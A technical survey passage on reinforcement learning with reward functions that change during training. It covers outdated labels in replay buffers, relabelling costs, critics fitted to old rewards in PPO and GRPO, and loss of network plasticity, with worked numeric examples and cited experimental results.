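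A stationary bonus can still reward the wrong thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that might ring some day. At the start, an agent can either play with a display that produces random digits and colours, or leave the display off and inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the paper's count-based bonus skips the inspection, because the changing display provides more observations that the agent has rarely seen. The paper analyses ideal policies, so better learning would not remove the problem.

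### When a learner can see the schedule

The same method can work for some scheduled rewards. If a penalty weight w changes during training, an engineer can add w to the inputs of the policy and critic, which makes the reward a fixed function of the state, the action and w. Bahrpeyma likewise treats an unchanged rule with a changing input as a fixed function over a larger state, and treats a revision of the rule's own parameters as a real change of reward.

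Conditioning the policy on changes in the reward requires a variable that captures all of them. A penalty weight, a curriculum stage or a visit count can serve as that variable. A retrained reward model has no practical equivalent, because its state consists of millions or billions of network weights. A version number would show that the reward model had changed, but not which answers the new version scores higher.

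If the variable changes within an episode, the learner also needs enough information to predict its next value. If it can see the step number, it can predict a weight that rises at step 100 of each episode, but not one that an engineer adjusts mid-episode after looking at a chart. If the variable changes only between episodes, the learner can treat it as a constant within each episode, however the engineer chose it. For example, the switching rule in the robotics curriculum depends on the history of the whole training run, but the policy would need to see only the current w.

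Even then, the network has to train on the values of w often enough to learn their effect. A single slow ramp from 0 to 0.5 visits each value once, so when w first reaches 0.4, the network has to extrapolate from lower values. Drawing w at random for each episode would give it repeated practice across the whole range, and the engineer could then set w to the desired value at the end. However, the network would use some of its capacity to learn behaviour for weights that nobody will use. The training job must also save w with its checkpoints, or a restart may reset the schedule.

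## Outdated reward labels in replay buffers

An off-policy learner usually saves each reward as a number, so after a reward change it trains on labels from two or more reward versions. Recalculating the old labels removes the mismatch and takes little compute if the scorer is a formula or a small network. It is less clear how much damage old labels do by themselves, because the experiment with the most severe collapse changed several things at the same time.

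### From a stored score to a wrong target

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly. An old label reaches its value estimates in four steps:

1. The robot takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. Version 1 of the reward function gives this transition the score r₁.
2. The learner saves (s, a, r₁, s') in its replay buffer.
3. An engineer switches to version 2. New transitions get version 2 scores, but r₁ stays in the buffer.
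4. The learner samples the old transition and computes its Q-learning target, r₁ + γ·max Q(s',a').

The target adds a version 1 reward to a value estimate already partly trained on version 2 rewards, so it is correct for neither version.

Suppose version 1 of a reward function gives 1.0 for driving fast and 0.7 for driving slowly, and version 2 subtracts 0.6 from the reward for driving fast, for safety. Both actions lead to a state worth 2.0 under version 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

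| Action | Reward label | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, old label | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.9×2.0 = 2.8 |
| Fast, current label | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.9×2.0 = 2.2 |
| Slow, same in both versions | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.9×2.0 = 2.5 |

If the critic already has the correct value of 2.2 for driving fast, one update on the old label with a step size of 0.1 moves it to 2.2 + 0.1×(2.8 − 2.2) = 2.26. If a share p of the sampled fast transitions have old labels, the estimate settles around 2.2 + 0.6p. Once p exceeds one half, this estimate is higher than the one for slow driving, and the robot chooses the wrong action.

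The error also spreads to earlier states. With 75% old labels, the estimate for driving fast is 2.65, so the learner overvalues state s by 0.15. The target for the state before s is then too high by 0.9×0.15 = 0.135, even if the reward label for that earlier step is current.

If a buffer discards its oldest data first, its last old label is gone once it has taken in as many new transitions as it can hold. Until then, the share of old labels can be much higher for some actions than for the buffer as a whole. A robot that has switched to slow driving adds few new examples of fast driving, so nearly all the fast examples still have version 1 labels. Training on these can lead the robot to drive fast again, and it then collects new fast examples with correct labels.

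### Multi-step returns and replay priorities

Many learners add up several rewards before they use a value estimate. A three-step target is

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + γ³·max Q(s_(t+3),a')

If all three rewards in a three-step target are 0.6 too high and the discount factor is 0.9, the labels alone raise the target by 0.6×(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.63, compared with 0.6 for a one-step target. If the three-step window spans a change in the reward function, a single return mixes rewards from different versions. If the buffer stores only the sum, nobody can correct the individual rewards later. For shaping terms, Bahrpeyma warns that mixing versions of a potential within a window can also break the cancellation that keeps shaping from changing the best policy.

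Prioritised replay also makes old labels more influential. It samples a transition more often if its temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between its target and the critic's current estimate, is large. Once the critic has learned the correct value of 2.2 for driving fast, a current label has an error of 0 and an old label has an error of 0.6, so the learner samples the transition with the old label more often.

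*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* describes this effect and measures it on a simulated running robot whose friction and joint damping changed halfway through training. Prioritised replay earned a reward of 11,835 per episode when nothing changed and 5,204 under the largest change. A method that gave less priority to the old transitions most affected by the change earned 11,895 and 9,856 in the same two conditions. The experiment changed the physics but not the reward function, so it supports the argument about priorities only by analogy.

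Priorities can also be out of date even after the stored rewards have been corrected. A buffer typically updates a transition's priority only when the learner samples it. A transition that the critic used to predict well therefore keeps its low priority, even if the new reward makes the old prediction badly wrong. Raising every priority to the same high value after a reward change would make the learner sample these transitions again.

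### A collapse under constantly changing weights

In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise a shaping reward while a team of agents trained. The agents learned with QMIX, an off-policy algorithm for teams that share one reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into one for the whole team. The replay buffer held 5,000 episodes, and each run lasted 100,000 episodes.

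The shaping potential was a weighted sum of five features, such as how close each agent was to its nearest target and how well the team avoided collisions. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, read an operator's instruction and set each weight between 0 and 5. The study compared four conditions with five random seeds each:

- QMIX without shaping.
- Unsmoothed updates, with new weights from the language model at every episode. The weights varied because the instruction changed on a schedule and because the model's answers to the same instruction varied.
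- Exponential smoothing, which set the weights to 0.2 times the model's latest answer plus 0.8 times the previous weights.
- A freeze schedule, which divided the run into phases and kept the weights fixed within each phase. The paper does not give the number of phases.

In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, agents can collect food only if enough of them load it at the same time. SMAC 3m, based on the video game StarCraft II, is a battle between two teams of three marines. The table gives the success or win rate in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

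| Condition | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| Unsmoothed updates | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Freeze schedule | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |

On Simple Spread, all five unsmoothed runs collapsed, ending between 11.7% and 18.0%. Smoothing and freezing both beat the unshaped baseline and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.32). In Level-Based Foraging, the team almost never succeeded without shaping, and even unsmoothed updates raised success to 95.0%.

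Keddouri and colleagues suggest that changing weights are most dangerous when a team is already competent without shaping but can still improve. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one environment of each kind, and the three environments differ in many other ways, including how often they give a reward.

### Which explanation fits the collapse

The paper proposes four causes: the changing potential breaks the shaping guarantee, the buffer fills with reward labels computed from old weights, the reward changes faster than the value function can adapt, and the changing shaping term makes the learning targets noisier. The main comparison cannot separate these causes, because smoothing and freezing the weights affect all four at once and no condition relabelled the buffer. The comparison shows that the shaping features themselves were not the problem, since the same features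 helped when their weights were steadier. The size of the shaping reward is also an unlikely cause, because it was only about 5% of the base reward.

The weights changed only between episodes, so there was no shaping residual within an episode. If the potential was also zero at the end of each episode, the broken guarantee is a weak explanation for the experiment's results.

Old labels from earlier instructions also seem unlikely to have caused the collapse alone. With a smoothing factor of 0.2, the weights complete 99% of any change within 21 episodes, so after a new instruction the smoothed runs trained on a buffer full of labels from the previous one, much like the unsmoothed runs. Yet the smoothed runs had the highest success rate. Smoothing mainly removes rapid variation in the language model's answers, and it would shrink independent fluctuations to about a third of their size. But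 those fluctuations also leave inconsistent labels in the buffer, so the result doesn't rule out the buffer's labels as a partial cause.

An additional test kept the same buffer and shaping method but replaced QMIX with VDN, which adds up the agents' values instead of using a mixing network. Success on Simple Spread was 80.0% without shaping and 75.2% with unsmoothed updates, with a standard deviation of about 11 points in both conditions. This is further evidence against the buffer as the cause of the severe collapse, which seems to depend on something about QMIX.

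Two further results from Keddouri and colleagues complicate the case for smoothing. In a sweep with one seed per smoothing factor, final success was 42.0% for 0.1, 86.0% for 0.2, 57.5% for 0.3 and 85.0% for 0.5. If slower changes were reliably safer, 0.1 should have done better than 0.5. The researchers also switched a trained team to the weights for a new instruction and trained it for another 5,000 episodes with those weights held fixed. Success still fell from 80% to 0.5% or less for all three instructions tested. They report no comparable run that continued with the old weights, so restarting the training may itself have caused the drop.

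A condition with relabelled rewards would have been the most informative addition, and it would have needed little extra storage or computation. The buffer would need to store the five feature values for s and for s', and the learner could multiply these ten numbers by the current weights whenever it sampled a transition. If performance recovered, that would suggest the old labels had caused the collapse. Otherwise, the moving reward or QMIX itself would be the more likely cause. Keddouri and colleagues leave tests of buffer size and update frequency to future work.

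### How relabelling works

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, avoided outdated labels by storing no rewards. Their replay buffer held observations and actions from nine Atari games, and the current reward model scored each transition when the learner used it. This was especially important for the expert demonstrations, which stayed in the buffer permanently and would otherwise have kept their first labels for the whole run. The buffer still stored each transition's replay priority, calculated when the learner last added or sampled it.

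*PEBBLE*, by contrast, relabels its whole buffer at once. A general version of the procedure is:

1. Store everything the reward function needs as input, including images or text if it reads them.
2. When the reward function changes, stop sampling from the buffer.
3. Score every stored transition with the new version.
4. Recompute any multi-step sums and reset the priorities.
5. Resume training.

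*PEBBLE* tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling significantly improved performance across ten runs. The paper shows the improvement only as learning curves, without giving numbers, so it is good evidence that relabelling helped on this task but a poor guide to how much it would help elsewhere. Ibarz and colleagues did not compare their method with one that kept old rewards.

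How often the reward changes determines whether to rescore the whole buffer at once or only the transitions the learner samples. Rescoring a buffer of N transitions takes N evaluations per reward update, while scoring on demand takes B evaluations per training step for a batch of size B. Rescoring the whole buffer takes fewer evaluations if the updates are more than N/B training steps apart, or about 3,900 steps for a buffer of a million transitions and a batch of 256.

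### What relabelling costs

Relabelling takes relatively little compute when the reward model is small. *PEBBLE* uses three small reward networks and can collect feedback every 20,000 steps. If this continued for a million steps and the buffer discarded nothing, the 50 updates would rescore 25.5 million transitions in total, which requires 76.5 million network evaluations. Over the same period, a learner that trains on a batch of 256 at every step processes 256 million transitions, and training on a transition takes more compute than rescoring it.

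*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, nevertheless calls the heavy computation needed for relabelling the main limitation of this kind of method. This matters most when the scorer is a large model. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), rendering an image and scoring it with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, added 20–22% to training time when it ran at every step, and 24–34% in a driving simulator. Those figures are for scoring each step once, and relabelling would repeat the scoring after every reward change.

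*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relabels the buffer with a small network instead of the vision-language model. The vision-language model only compares pairs of images, and the small network learns a potential from these comparisons. The paper does not test the method without relabelling. Bahrpeyma also points out that the paper's description leaves unclear whether the method recomputes both terms of each shaping reward. Updating γΦ(s') but not Φ(s) would create a new mismatch within a single transition.

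Scoring can also run in the background. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a vision-language model scores stored clips while training continues, and clips it hasn't scored yet get the average of earlier scores. These scores determine only how often the learner samples each clip. The same design would work for rewards, but the buffer would mix old and new rewards until the background job finished.

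Relabelling also cannot supply behaviour that the buffer lacks. If the delivery robot has always driven fast, there are few slow trips to rescore.

Some kinds of relabelling also hurt performance. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied policies that take a set of weights for several objectives as input. Rescoring stored experience with different weights from those the policy had been following lowered performance by 2.9 standard deviations on a swimming task and 4.0 on a running task. Changes to the buffer's storage, partitioning, eviction and capacity caused no detectable harm in 256 runs, so the paper attributes the drop to the relabelling itself. This differs from updating labels to match a single current reward function, but it shows that correctly recalculated rewards don't guarantee useful training data.

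### Choosing a remedy

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of storing rewards under a changing potential, so the choice has to be based on how each method works and on separate experiments.

| Remedy | Effect on old labels | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the buffer | Replaces them with current ones | Scoring cost; needs the original inputs |
| Store reward components | Recombines them with current weights | Works only if the components themselves stay the same |
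| Shorten or empty the buffer | Removes them | Discards useful experience |
| Slow the reward updates | Reduces the differences between labels, or lets old ones expire | The learner pursues the old reward for longer |

Storing the reward components is the best option if only their weights change. It gives exact labels with almost no computation. The robotics curriculum in the previous section did this with its task and behaviour rewards. Storing components doesn't help if a team retrains the network that produces one of them.

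Emptying the buffer is simple and needs no scorer, but it discards information about how the environment works, which is still valid after the reward changes. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this trade-off for changes in the environment. It favours discarding old data after large changes, but finds that the data remains useful after small ones. Keeping only a short window of recent data helps only if this removes enough outdated data to make up for the smaller sample. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for data from old policies, where a short window raises variance and a long one pulls the learner towards earlier behaviour. When the reward changes, relabelling often avoids this trade-off because it corrects the reward in each transition and keeps the rest.

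An empty buffer may hurt performance only temporarily. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) trained racing agents on five generated reward functions, with and without a second buffer from the previous round of reward design. The extra buffer could help considerably early in training, but the final policies behaved similarly. This agrees with the robotics comparison in the previous section, where emptying the buffer made little difference to final performance.

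If the reward function is frozen in phases, each phase should last longer than the buffer takes to turn over. With a buffer of 5,000 episodes and phases of 20,000, the learner trains on a mix of old and new labels for the first quarter of each phase after the first. With phases shorter than 5,000 episodes, the buffer never clears of old labels. Updating the reward function less often also gives the critic time to adapt, which relabelling does not, so it can be worth combining freezing with relabelling.

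### Queues of scored answers in language-model training

PPO and GRPO have no large replay buffer, but many systems generate answers in advance and train on them later. In one experiment in *Sampler Replay* (2026), the system generated 64 minibatches at a time and then made 64 updates, so the data were between 0 and 63 updates old. On a number puzzle, neither of the two methods tested could learn without a correction for old data.

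Such corrections usually compare an answer's probability under the current policy with its probability when the system generated it. They don't account for changes in the reward, so an answer that is exactly as probable as before gets a correction factor of 1, even if the current grader would score it completely differently. *Policy as Data* notes that researchers mostly treat old data as a problem of old policies. If a team changes the grader after 32 of the 64 updates, the remaining 32 minibatches keep their old scores unless the system rescores them.

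Old scores can persist even when the system generates new answers. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for training models to reason about video, stores a priority for each prompt and replaces it only with a higher one. It also uses this priority to add a bonus of up to 0.15 to the reward. If a faulty grader once inflated a prompt's priority, fixing the grader would not lower it.

Rescoring a queue is slow if the reward requires a lot of computation. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a more elaborate reward calculation increased the time spent on the reward stage from 0.40 to 19.22 seconds per training step, about a third of the step's total time. A system can avoid scoring answers twice by waiting to score them until just before it trains on them.

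A group-relative baseline is especially sensitive to mixed reward versions because it cancels an offset only when the whole group shares it. Suppose four answers to a prompt have true scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the first two were scored by a reward version that adds 1.0 to everything. Their recorded scores are 1.2 and 1.4, which raises the group mean to 1.0, so the two worst answers get positive advantages and the two best get negative ones.

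| True score | Correct advantage | Recorded score | Advantage in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The mean of the recorded scores is 1.0, so training reinforces the two worst answers and discourages the two best. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs. The offset only needs to exceed 0.2 to reinforce the second-worst answer and discourage the second-best.

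Two reward models can differ by such an offset because their zero points are arbitrary. A mixed group can arise if several scoring servers load a new reward model at different times, or if the system scores each answer as soon as it is complete. In the second case, the old model tends to score the short answers and the new model the long ones, so the difference in zero points acts as an unintended reward or penalty for length.

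The fix is to score all the answers in a group with the same reward version. Every score needs a version tag so that the trainer can detect a mixed group and rescore or discard it.

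## Value estimates and networks fitted to the old reward

After the reward function changes, the critic may still predict scores from the old version, even if the new version scores every answer in the batch. PPO trains on the difference between score and prediction, so outdated predictions distort the update. More training usually corrects the critic. But a network that has trained on old targets for a long time may also have become worse at learning, so it may adapt slowly or never fully.

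### A critic that expects the old scores

Suppose a critic has learned that answers earn 1.0 on average. A new reward model scores every answer 2.0 higher, so the average is now 3.0. An answer that scores 2.8 is slightly below average, and its correct advantage is 2.8 − 3.0 = −0.2. The critic still predicts 1.0, so the training code computes an advantage of +1.8, and the update makes this below-average answer more likely.

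If each update closes 10% of the remaining gap, the critic's prediction after n updates is 3.0 − 2.0×0.9ⁿ.

| Updates since the change | Critic's prediction | Advantage of the answer scoring 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +1.80 |
| 10 | 2.30 | +0.50 |
| 22 | 2.80 | about 0 |
| 44 | 2.98 | −0.18 |

The sign stays wrong for about 22 updates, or longer if the answer's score is closer to the average. For an answer scoring 2.98, the sign stays wrong for about 44 updates.

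Good answers get the same error, so an answer scoring 3.2 has an advantage of +2.2 instead of +0.2. Over enough samples the extra 2.0 cancels out, because the policy cannot make all its answers more likely at once. In a finite batch, it cancels only partly and adds noise to the update. If half the answers score 2.8 and half score 3.2, the average squared advantage rises from 0.04 to 4.04, which increases the update's variance roughly a hundredfold. PPO's clipping also interferes with the cancellation, since it stops raising an answer's probability at the same ratio whether the advantage is 1.8 or 2.2.

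### How an old critic can change the length of answers

The error no longer cancels if the critic's predictions for later tokens enter the advantage. Most PPO code uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which first computes a temporal-difference error for each token and then adds up the later errors with shrinking weights. Without discounting, the formulas are

δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

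A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, so the advantage is the final score minus the prediction at the current token. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the later predictions still affect the advantage.

Suppose the old critic predicts 1.0 at every token and all answers now earn 3.0. The temporal-difference error is 2.0 at the last token and zero everywhere else. If the policy ends its answer at the current token, that token gets an advantage of 2.0. If it writes another 50 tokens first, the current token gets 2.0×0.95⁵⁰ = 0.15. The update therefore favours stopping, even though both answers earn the same reward.

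A fall in the reward has the opposite effect. When the length penalty in the first section lowered the average reward from 0.79 to 0.34, a critic fitted to the old reward would have made ending an answer look bad. The penalty could therefore have pushed the policy towards longer answers at first.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) observed a related failure with a fixed reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics and, following common practice, started the critic from a reward model's weights. A reward model learns to score only complete responses, and this one gave lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose over the course of each response, which gave the early tokens falsely positive advantages. The model's responses became much shorter, and its accuracy fell as soon as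 training began. The grader checked only the final answer and was unlikely to favour short responses, so the researchers attributed the collapse to the critic.

The same paper argues that any value function can be used in GAE without biasing the policy update. Its derivation supports only the narrower claim that the prediction at the current token drops out on average. The predictions at later tokens stay in the formula whenever λ is below 1.

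### What subtracting an average can fix

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage before the update. If λ = 1, this removes a shift that is the same for every answer. It does not remove a shift that differs by prompt. Suppose the new reward model adds 3.0 to answers on mathematics prompts and 1.0 to answers on coding prompts, while the critic still expects 1.0 for both:

| Answer | Correct advantage | With the old critic | After subtracting the batch mean of 2.0 |
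|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, better | +0.2 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics, worse | −0.2 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| Coding, better | +0.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Coding, worse | −0.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

The update reinforces both mathematics answers and discourages both coding answers, including the better one.

A group-relative baseline removes both kinds of shift from the first batch, as long as one reward version scores the whole group.

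### Bootstrapping and target networks add delay

Robots and game-playing agents often receive a reward at every step, and their critics usually learn by bootstrapping, which trains the estimate for one state towards the reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. After the reward function changes, the critic therefore corrects its outdated estimates using targets that include other outdated estimates.

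If a new reward function adds 2.0 at every step of an endless task and γ = 0.99, the true value of every state rises by 2.0/(1 − 0.99) = 200. Each full round of one-step updates over all states closes only 1% of the remaining gap between the estimates and the new values, so closing 90% of the original gap takes about 229 rounds.

Many value-learning algorithms also use a target network, a second copy of the critic that supplies the estimates for next states. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as one of several tricks for stabilising training. It typically changes more slowly than the main network, which delays learning after a reward change. Suppose the changed reward comes only at the end of a 50-step episode and the learner refreshes the target network every 10,000 updates. With one-step targets, the new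 information moves back by one state per refresh and takes about 500,000 updates to reach the start. Multi-step targets and generalisation between similar states shorten the delay. A team that refits its critic should also copy it into the target network, or the old copy will pull the estimates back toward their old values.

A critic can avoid this delay by learning from Monte Carlo returns, which add up the rewards received until the end of the episode and contain no predictions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly all methods for language models assign credit this way. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained the critic on full returns (λ = 1) but used a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. The model scored 60 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 33 when the critic and policy used the same λ.

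When an episode is cut short, bootstrapping from a poor critic can work worse than simply assuming no further reward. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), system crashes cut some episodes short, and assuming zero future reward for them led to faster learning and higher final success than using the critic's estimate.

### Refitting the critic before the policy moves

The most direct remedy is to hold the policy fixed, score fresh answers with the new reward, and train the critic on the results before resuming policy training. There seem to be no published measurements of this after a mid-run reward change. The closest evidence comes from the start of language-model training, when the critic is wrong because it has not yet been fitted to the policy.

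*VAPO* trained its critic for 50 steps before training the policy. Without this step, its score fell from 60 to about 11, and the model collapsed as it did with ordinary PPO, which scored 5. Yuan and colleagues compared different amounts of initial critic training. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that more than 100 steps of critic training leads to overfitting.

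The critic's error in that study fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as learning the range of the rewards and the slow stage as learning which tokens lead to good answers. By this account, a critic should recover quickly from a uniform shift in rewards but take longer if different answers start to score well. They also observed that a well-fitted critic matters more when the policy starts stronger, because there is more skill to disrupt. A policy halfway through training usually has such skill.

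Fresh answers from the current policy may not cover all the critic needs to learn. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.0% of their initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic prepared on answers from policies of different strengths made better early predictions than one prepared only on the initial policy's answers, and the policy trained with it reached a higher final score. The two critics also trained on different amounts of data, so variety may not explain the whole gain. After a reward change, a team could get similar variety by rescoring answers from earlier in the run under the new reward.

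Refitting takes up little of a training run if the reward changes once, but much more if it changes often. A 50-step refit is 1% of a 5,000-step run. If a new reward model arrived after every 100 policy steps, refitting for 50 steps each time would take up a third of all steps.

### Resetting the critic, speeding it up or dropping it

Resetting the critic erases its old predictions but replaces them with arbitrary ones. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a randomly initialised critic made the policy collapse immediately. Training the critic first prevented the collapse. Setting the constant term in the critic's output to 0.1 also prevented it, and let the policy start learning at once. A critic should therefore be refitted after a reset. The result also suggests a shortcut when every prediction is off by the same amount. In the opening example, adding 2.0 to the critic's constant term would correct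 every prediction without retraining.

In language models, engineers can reset only the value head, the small final layer that turns the network's internal features into a prediction. Shen and colleagues found that a new head can dominate early training. In a 35-billion-parameter model, the head had 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm, a measure of update size, in the first ten updates. Starting the head with smaller weights lowered the average error over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45.

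Raising the critic's learning rate lets it catch up while the policy continues to train. Yuan and colleagues and *VAPO* both set the critic's rate to twice the policy's, and *VAPO* explains that the critic has to keep pace with the policy. Shen and colleagues use five times the policy's rate and train the critic twice on each batch. None of the three tests the learning rate separately. In the opening example, closing 20% of the gap per update instead of 10% would shorten the period of wrong signs from 22 updates to 11, and closing 50% would shorten it to 4. But a critic that learns this fast also fits random variation in the scores.

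Dropping the critic removes the lag altogether. The cost shows up in comparisons with a fixed reward:

| Comparison | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME 2024, 32 billion parameters | 38.9 | 48.8 |
| *VAPO*, AIME 2024, 32 billion parameters | 50 | 60 |
| Shen and colleagues, seven benchmarks, 35 billion parameters | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Shen and colleagues, five benchmarks, 397 billion parameters | 85.1 | 87.3 |

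These gaps overstate the critic's contribution, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, Shen and colleagues also used the critic to choose prompts of suitable difficulty for their 35-billion-parameter model, which scored 79.0 without this selection. The critic also lengthened each of their training steps by 27–40%.

Dropping the critic works best if the policy writes several answers per prompt. With one answer per prompt, methods that use a batch average as the baseline have the same baseline for hard and easy prompts. In Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter runs, two such methods improved at first and then declined. Their best scores were 70.4 and 67.4, compared with 80.9 for the critic-based method.

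A team can also stop using the critic temporarily, until it has recovered. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two grid-based puzzle games and replaced the critic's predictions with the average score for the first 50 steps in one game and 25 in the other. This made learning faster and more stable, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps. The temporary replacement would suit a reward change well, because the policy keeps learning from a current baseline while the critic refits.

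*EVPO* automates the switch using explained variance, the share of the variation in scores that the critic predicts:

EV = 1 − Var(score − prediction)/Var(score)

*EVPO* uses the critic when the critic's explained variance is positive, and the average score otherwise. It beat both PPO and GRPO on four tasks. On the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, its success rate was 60.4%, against 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. After a reward change, however, the rule can fail to detect that the critic is wrong. Adding a constant doesn't change variance, so a critic whose predictions are all 2.0 too low has the same explained variance as a correct one. *EVPO* also computes explained variance separately for each prompt, so it would miss a shift that affects all answers to one prompt equally. Tracking the average difference between score and prediction, separately for each type of prompt, would reveal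 both problems.

### Networks that fit new targets less well

More critic training will not fully solve the problem if the network has lost some of its ability to learn. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it can affect the policy as well as the critic.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that altering an image classifier's early training data can have a lasting effect. They altered the data for the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes, gradually removing the alteration, then trained every network on the full set of images with correct labels for the last 1,500.

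| Early training data | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Some wrong labels, redrawn at every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Some wrong labels, kept until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images at first, then more | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Changing labels most closely resemble a changing reward, but training on a growing set of correctly labelled images harmed predictions on new images the most, even though training errors barely differed. A critic could likewise fit the answers it was trained on and still predict badly on new prompts, so a team should test it on prompts kept out of training.

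Igl and colleagues suggest that networks reuse old features that are still somewhat useful, even when better ones are available. In another experiment, early features that were almost useless for the final task did less harm than moderately useful ones. A small revision of a reward might therefore leave worse features behind than a complete replacement, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

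One remedy, ITER, periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current policy and critic, then continues with it. It improved PPO's performance on several games with fixed rewards. After a reward change, a team would have to modify ITER to copy only the policy, since copying the critic would also copy its outdated predictions.

Lyle and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a critic under a changing reward. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and changed the function to be predicted 30 times, keeping the images the same. Small networks fitted later functions less well in the same number of updates, while the largest networks, with about a million parameters, improved over successive functions. In a second experiment, they took networks from different stages of training on Atari games and trained them to predict random functions. Networks from later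 stages did modestly worse in most games. The games' rewards had never changed, so the policy's improvement and the moving value estimates were enough to cause some loss of the ability to fit new functions.

### Resetting networks on a schedule

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed how badly early training can damage a network. In one test, the learner trained 100,000 times on the first 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot, then continued normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new data points. In another test, a robot that trained too often on its early data performed poorly, but a fresh network learned quickly from the data this robot had collected, so the problem was in the network rather than the data.

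The researchers then reset some or all of each network's layers at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results:

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last layer | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

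Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the network could relearn from the replay buffer. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly. If the reward has changed, the stored data must be relabeled with the new reward before a reset, or the fresh network will learn the old reward again.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that never changed a reward:

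| Experiment | What changed during training | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues, images | Labels or amount of data | None, but changing labels are similar |
| Lyle and colleagues, images | Function to predict | None, but close to a critic's situation |
| Lyle and colleagues, Atari | Policy, data and value estimates | None |
| Nikishin and colleagues | Policy, data and value estimates | None |
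| Freitag and colleagues, reward curricula | Weight of a behaviour penalty | Yes |

Only the reward curricula described earlier tested a reset at an actual reward change, and they give little reason to recommend one.

### Recent results, including language models

*AltNet* (2025) lists several things that accompany plasticity loss, including inactive neurons and growing weights, but notes that the underlying cause is still unknown. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of randomness in a PPO policy's actions significantly affects plasticity loss. On-policy learning therefore does not prevent the problem. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an ant-like robot trained with PPO got worse at adjusting its gait as the ground's friction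 kept changing. That experiment changed the environment rather than the reward.

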